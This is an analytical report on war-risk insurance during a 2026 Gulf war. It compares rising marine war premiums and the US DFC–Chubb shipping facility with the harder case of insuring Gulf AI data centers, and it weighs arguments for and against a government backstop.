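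Other changes in 2026 made Gulf projects more attractive even as the war made them riskier. According to Fattah and colleagues, the Trump administration eased export restrictions on the UAE, letting G42 and certain other companies buy advanced AI chips without US approval for each purchase. An investor might have accepted a project's expected return of 12% before the war but require 15.8% because of it. If easier access to chips raised the expected return to 16%, the investor would still go ahead, and the announcement would not reveal a risk premium of almost six points.

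## Government-backed cover for ships, and whether it could extend to data centers

Soon after the war began, the US government offered to share the war losses of ships in the Gulf, backed by $20 billion. It is not known to have offered anything similar to data center owners, although private insurers cut back cover far more on land than at sea.

### How a ship pays for war cover

Shipowners buy war insurance separately from the policy that covers collisions and engine failures. War insurance typically pays for damage by missiles, drones, mines, terrorists and pirates (Argus Media, *War risk insurance and AWRP*, 2026). The basic premium is a tiny share of the ship's value. At the same rate, insuring an average family car would cost less than £1 a year, according to the Lloyd's Market Association (2026), the trade body for underwriters at Lloyd's.

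A committee of London insurers keeps a list of dangerous waters. When a ship enters them, its owner pays an additional premium, set as a share of the ship's value, for cover that lasts one voyage or about a week. If the danger rises, insurers can cancel at a few days' notice and offer the cover again at a new price. Shipowners also insure each other's liabilities, such as those for oil spills, through clubs. Dyson (2026) reported that in the first days of the war, all 12 of the main clubs gave 72 hours' notice that they were cancelling parts of their war cover. Most planned to offer it again on new terms, and their main liability cover continued.

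Rates rose within days. A broker at Marsh put the peak at 10% of a ship's value, about forty times the pre-war rate (Recamara, 2026, *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles*). Fighting resumed in the Strait of Hormuz on 27 June, and Houthi attacks over the summer raised prices in the Red Sea too. The September rates come from LaRocco (2026), *War Risk Claims Top $2 Billion as Shipping Attacks Spread Beyond Hormuz*, and Saul (2026), *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle*. The table also includes figures from Insurance Journal (2026) for March and Alhurra for July, and applies each rate to a large crude oil tanker worth $140 million.

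| Date in 2026 | Waters | Share of ship's value | Cost for the tanker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | Gulf | 0.15% to 0.25% | $210,000 to $350,000 | Argus Media, Dyson |
| 3 March | Gulf, without passing Hormuz | Up to 1% | $1.4 million | Dyson |
| Mid-March | Hormuz | About 5% | $7 million | Insurance Journal |
| Late June | Hormuz | 3% to 8% | $4.2 million to $11.2 million | Recamara |
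| July | Hormuz | 7.5% to 10% | $10.5 million to $14 million | Alhurra |
| Early September | Hormuz | Up to 10% | $14 million | LaRocco |
| Late September | Hormuz | 6% to 9% | $8.4 million to $12.6 million | Saul |
| Late September | Yanbu, Saudi-linked tankers | About 3% | $4.2 million | Saul |
| Late September | Red Sea, no Saudi link | 0.2% to 0.3% | $280,000 to $420,000 | Saul |

Most of these rates come from brokers or unnamed people in the market, and they vary with a ship's flag, owner and cargo. The rates for June are the least certain. *Lloyd's, Chubb launch Hormuz war risk cover* (Cueto, 2026) gives a range of 0.8% to 1.5%, far below Recamara's, but takes it from a Lloyd's List article that may date from earlier in the war. No rates are known for the months after September.

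The last two rows cover the same sea in the same week, but a Saudi connection multiplied the price by at least ten because the Houthis had vowed to attack only ships linked to Saudi Arabia. Quotes reached 7% at Saudi ports farther south, near Yemen. Iran's threats against American companies gave underwriters of data centers the same reason to base prices on a company's nationality.

David Osler of Lloyd's List told LaRocco that by early September insurers had received more than 70 war claims for ships, worth about $2 billion. These are separate from the political violence claims on land, which came to a similar sum. Osler said much higher premiums would offset the claims. He estimated that war insurance was adding $7 or $8 to the price of a barrel of oil. That fits the $14 million premium in the table, which comes to $7 a barrel for a tanker carrying two million barrels.

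### Why a building is harder to price

An insurer of ships only has to judge the coming week. An insurer of buildings normally has to judge a year, and most of the loss depends on how many weeks of that year are at war. Suppose a data center has a 0.5% chance of destruction in each week of open fighting and a 0.01% chance in each quiet week. The expected loss for the year is roughly

- 0.5% of its value if there is no fighting;
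- 5.4% if there are ten weeks of fighting;
- 15.2% if there are 30.

In March 2026 nobody knew which of those years was coming. An underwriter who charged Aon's 5% would have made a large profit in the first case and a ruinous loss in the third. A marine underwriter could charge 5% in a bad week and 1% in a calm one, and would charge nothing to ships that stayed out of the area.

The rates for ships and buildings therefore can't be compared directly. A rate of 5% a year on a building is about 0.1% a week, so the 5% charged for a week's cover on a tanker in mid-March was about fifty times as high.

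Insuring a data center on a ship's terms, with cheap cover that the insurer can cancel on 72 hours' notice, would be possible in principle but close to useless. Once missile attacks began, the insurer would cancel the cover or raise its price, and the owner couldn't move the building out of danger. A bank with a ten-year loan could hardly accept such a policy as security.

Some ships had the same problem. Claims Journal's *Lloyd's Market Engaging With US on Gulf Maritime Plan, Officials Say* (2026) reports that about 1,000 vessels, with hulls worth more than $25 billion, were in or near the Gulf on 5 March. Ships inside the Gulf could leave only through the strait. Dyson explains that war policies can also pay for a trapped ship, but only after it has been trapped for six months, a year or longer. By the end of August the war had lasted six months, and Osler reported soon afterwards that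 underwriters feared billions of dollars in total-loss claims if the crisis persisted.

### The $40 billion American facility

On 3 March President Trump ordered the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the government's overseas investment arm, to insure Gulf shipping "at a very reasonable price", S&P Global reported. On 11 March the DFC named the insurance group Chubb as lead underwriter of a $20 billion plan. AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Travelers, Liberty Mutual, Starr and CNA joined in early April. Together with Chubb they added another $20 billion, according to Maritime Professional's *DFC, Chubb Announce Additional Partners and Maritime Reinsurance Coverage* (2026).

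Chubb sets the facility's prices and terms, issues the policies and handles the claims, as Chubb (2026) set out in March. The other insurers reinsure Chubb. The policies cover war damage to the ship and its cargo, and the owner's liability to others. The DFC and other government agencies decide which ships qualify. They check applicants against sanctions lists and ask about the ship's owners, crew and cargo, and the banks that financed it.

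The $40 billion is a rolling limit, so when one voyage ends safely, the same money can back the next. If each ship and its cargo are worth $250 million and spend a week at risk, the facility can insure 160 voyages at once and more than 8,000 in a year. Data centers are at risk all year, so insuring them would tie up the money for the whole year. The $40 billion would cover the $30 billion first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus and ten other data centers worth $1 billion each.

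Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, told analysts in April that the insurers take 50% of the risk and the government takes the rest. No known public document specifies which side pays first. If they share each loss equally, a sunken $140 million tanker costs each side $70 million. If the insurers had to pay out their full $20 billion first, the government would have owed nothing even on claims equal to the total reported by September. Greenberg's description sounds more like equal shares of each loss.

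He also disclosed that the cover was for ships in convoys escorted by the US Navy, and that a ship had to buy it to join one. Officials had not made this condition explicit before. *Chubb Says U.S. Hormuz Insurance Backstop Stalled* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the convoys had not begun. By about mid-May the facility had insured no ships, according to *Washington's $40 billion Hormuz insurance fix* (Sellers). The United States had guided two ships through the strait early that month, but no larger operation had followed. A DFC spokesperson said the cover was available "if needed".

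In June S&P Global wrote that the government program "did not take off rapidly". That month Chubb also launched a private scheme with Lloyd's syndicates, which offers up to $200 million each for a ship's hull, its liabilities and its cargo. It is unknown whether any ship has used the government program since then.

### Did ships need the money?

London insurers said from the start that the government had misread the problem. On 23 March the Lloyd's Market Association called reports that cover was canceled or unaffordable "not accurate". It had surveyed the main marine war insurers at Lloyd's in the week after the fighting started, and 88% of those that replied were still willing to insure ships. At least 11 people had died by 23 March, and the association argued that crews and owners were staying away because the voyage was too dangerous.

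The association represents companies that stood to lose business to Chubb, and insurers' willingness to cover ships is no measure of the price they charged. Its account also leaves out the first few days. On 3 March David Smith of the broker McGill & Partners told Dyson that a tanker owner might struggle to find any underwriter for a trip through Hormuz. But cover did return quickly, though at a high price, and people outside Lloyd's agreed about why ships stayed away. Rahul Kapoor, who heads shipping research at S&P Global Energy, said in June that ships stayed out of the strait because of concern for the safety of crews, cargo and vessels, not because of insurance.

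One figure seems to contradict this. The World Economic Forum's *How war in the Middle East is turning governments into insurers* (2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that 329 vessels in the Gulf needed about $352 billion of cover, and says private insurers no longer provided it. That is more than $1 billion per vessel, while the average hull in the region was worth roughly $25 million. Most of the total must therefore be liability cover, such as for oil spills, and the Lloyd's Market Association says the clubs' liability cover can't be canceled.

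Ships could not have used the American cover without a convoy, so the lack of orders in May doesn't settle whether shipowners wanted state-backed cover. India provides better evidence. Its government guaranteed $1.4 billion of a $1.5 billion pool for ships and cargo linked to the country, and the pool issued more than 1,600 policies within weeks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Shields Supply Chains with National War-Risk Insurance Pool*. War premiums fell by 35% to 40% from their peak, though lulls in the fighting may explain much of that. Shipowners evidently wanted state-backed cover when they could get it, even if private cover existed.

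The London objection is much weaker for data centers. Marine insurers kept selling cover, but Aon says the maximum cover for one data center fell by about 97%. A captain who refuses to risk 20 sailors will not change his mind because of a better policy. A data center needs few people to run it, so its owner mostly risks money, which insurance can replace.

### Public insurers that might cover a data center

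The DFC is the obvious candidate because it already sells political risk insurance on land. It usually covers up to $1 billion per project, which is ten times what private insurers offered in April but only 3% of the cost of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. The obstacle is that the Gulf's data centers are in rich countries (the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain), while the World Economic Forum notes that this insurance has historically gone to conservation and growth projects in developing economies. Congress loosened the country rules in December 2025, but rich countries still face tighter conditions than poor ones. Data centers would fit the "strategic sectors" in which the DFC invests, which Global Reinsurance says include modern infrastructure and advanced technology.

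The World Bank's guarantee agency, MIGA, sells similar cover, including against war. Its treaty counts the Gulf states as developing members, whatever their income, so investments there can qualify. But MIGA covers only cross-border investment. Amazon could apply for cover on a site in Bahrain, or Brookfield on one in Qatar, but Humain could not apply to cover its own investment in Riyadh. MIGA is also small for this purpose, issuing less than $10 billion of new guarantees a year worldwide.

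An export credit agency helps foreign customers buy goods from its own country. The US Export-Import Bank can guarantee a loan for up to 85% of the price of American equipment, or about $550 million for the hypothetical data center with $650 million of servers. If a missile destroyed the servers and the owner stopped paying, the agency would repay the lender and then pursue the owner for the money, so the owner would still bear the loss. Domestic content rules could reduce the guaranteed amount, because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips.

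None of these bodies is known to have offered, proposed or refused war cover for a Gulf data center in 2026. They seldom announce refusals, so they may well have held private talks.

In August, Saudi officials met British insurers to discuss a plan for the state to share war losses, according to Financial News' *Insurers also fear the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea* (2026). The cabinet later approved a national insurance pool led by the reinsurer Saudi Re. It will cover ships, shipowners' liabilities, and cargo traveling by land, sea or air, but buildings are not on the list. AI chips might therefore be covered on their way to a Saudi data center but lose that cover soon after delivery.

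Governments elsewhere insure buildings against missiles. Israel compensates owners for direct war damage from a fund financed by property taxes, and its system is the closest working model for the Gulf. Public insurers have also supported individual projects in Ukraine, but in much smaller amounts. In 2023, MIGA guaranteed about $9 million for an industrial park in Lviv, less than 1% of the value of a $1 billion data center.

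### The case for a backstop

One argument for extending government cover to data centers is that private insurers can't fully cover the largest campuses even in peacetime, and they offer less cover during a war, just when owners need it. A government also doesn't have to hold capital in advance for the worst year, because it can borrow after a disaster and repay over decades.

That matters most if private prices are far above the expected loss. Suppose cheap power saves a $1 billion data center $15 million a year in the Gulf, and the expected war loss is $10 million a year, so the project is worth building there. If private insurers charge 5%, or $50 million, to cover the cost of their capital and their uncertainty about the risk, nobody will build it. A government that charged $12 million could make the project possible and still come out ahead on average.

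Supporters also argue that the owners' losses result from their government's foreign policy, so taxpayers, on whose behalf the government acts, should bear part of them. Iran chose Amazon and most of the other companies it threatened for their links to the United States. The US government helped to launch the Abu Dhabi campus and then went to war with Iran, which threatened the campus. The argument is stronger for a site that opened before the war than for one whose owner chose the location afterwards.

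### The case against

The backstop would do harm if the expected war loss in the example were $20 million a year. That is more than the $15 million saved on power, so the data center should go somewhere else. With free state cover, the owner would still keep the $15 million saving, but taxpayers would bear the $20 million loss, leaving the two together $5 million a year worse off. A government could avoid this by charging the expected loss, but it would have to estimate that loss first. Private prices are only a rough guide, and companies would press officials to accept a low estimate.

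Cheap public cover may also drive out private cover. Market participants raised that worry about the shipping plan in March, according to (Re)in Asia's *Concerns surface on US government's Gulf shipping insurance plan* (2026). The concern is smaller on land while private insurers offer such low limits, but specialists such as Lancashire and Mosaic had begun to expand there at the new prices. If the government undercut them, it would deter the private insurers it was waiting for.

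If the US government insured a building on the Abu Dhabi campus while at war with Iran, the site would become a better target, because the US Treasury would have to pay for each hit. The liability might make a president more cautious about bombing Iran, or might give Iran something to bargain with.

A government that insured data centers would also have a legal conflict of interest, because the claims it paid would depend on its own description of the fighting. Mahmoud Abuwasel, a disputes lawyer, told Sellers that the official American position that this is "not a war" can affect whether war cover applies. Many policies avoid this problem by including undeclared hostilities, but a government policy would still need a plain trigger, such as damage by a missile or drone, whoever launched it.

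The shipping precedent is also weakest on the point supporters most need to make, which is why taxpayers should bear the risk. About a fifth of the world's oil passes through Hormuz, and much of it has no other way out, so governments everywhere had a reason to keep ships moving. An American company that can't insure a data center near Abu Dhabi can build in Texas or Norway instead. Users in the Gulf would then get slower service and their governments would lose an industry, so Gulf taxpayers have a much stronger reason than American ones to pay for a backstop.

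Gulf governments also control the air defenses, so they could offer cover only to sites they protect, as Washington tried to do with its convoys. The cover would change little for the state's own companies. If a missile hit a Humain site, Saudi Arabia would bear most of the loss with or without a policy. The cover would instead benefit the banks and foreign shareholders Humain hopes to attract, and cloud companies such as Amazon that put their own servers in the kingdom.
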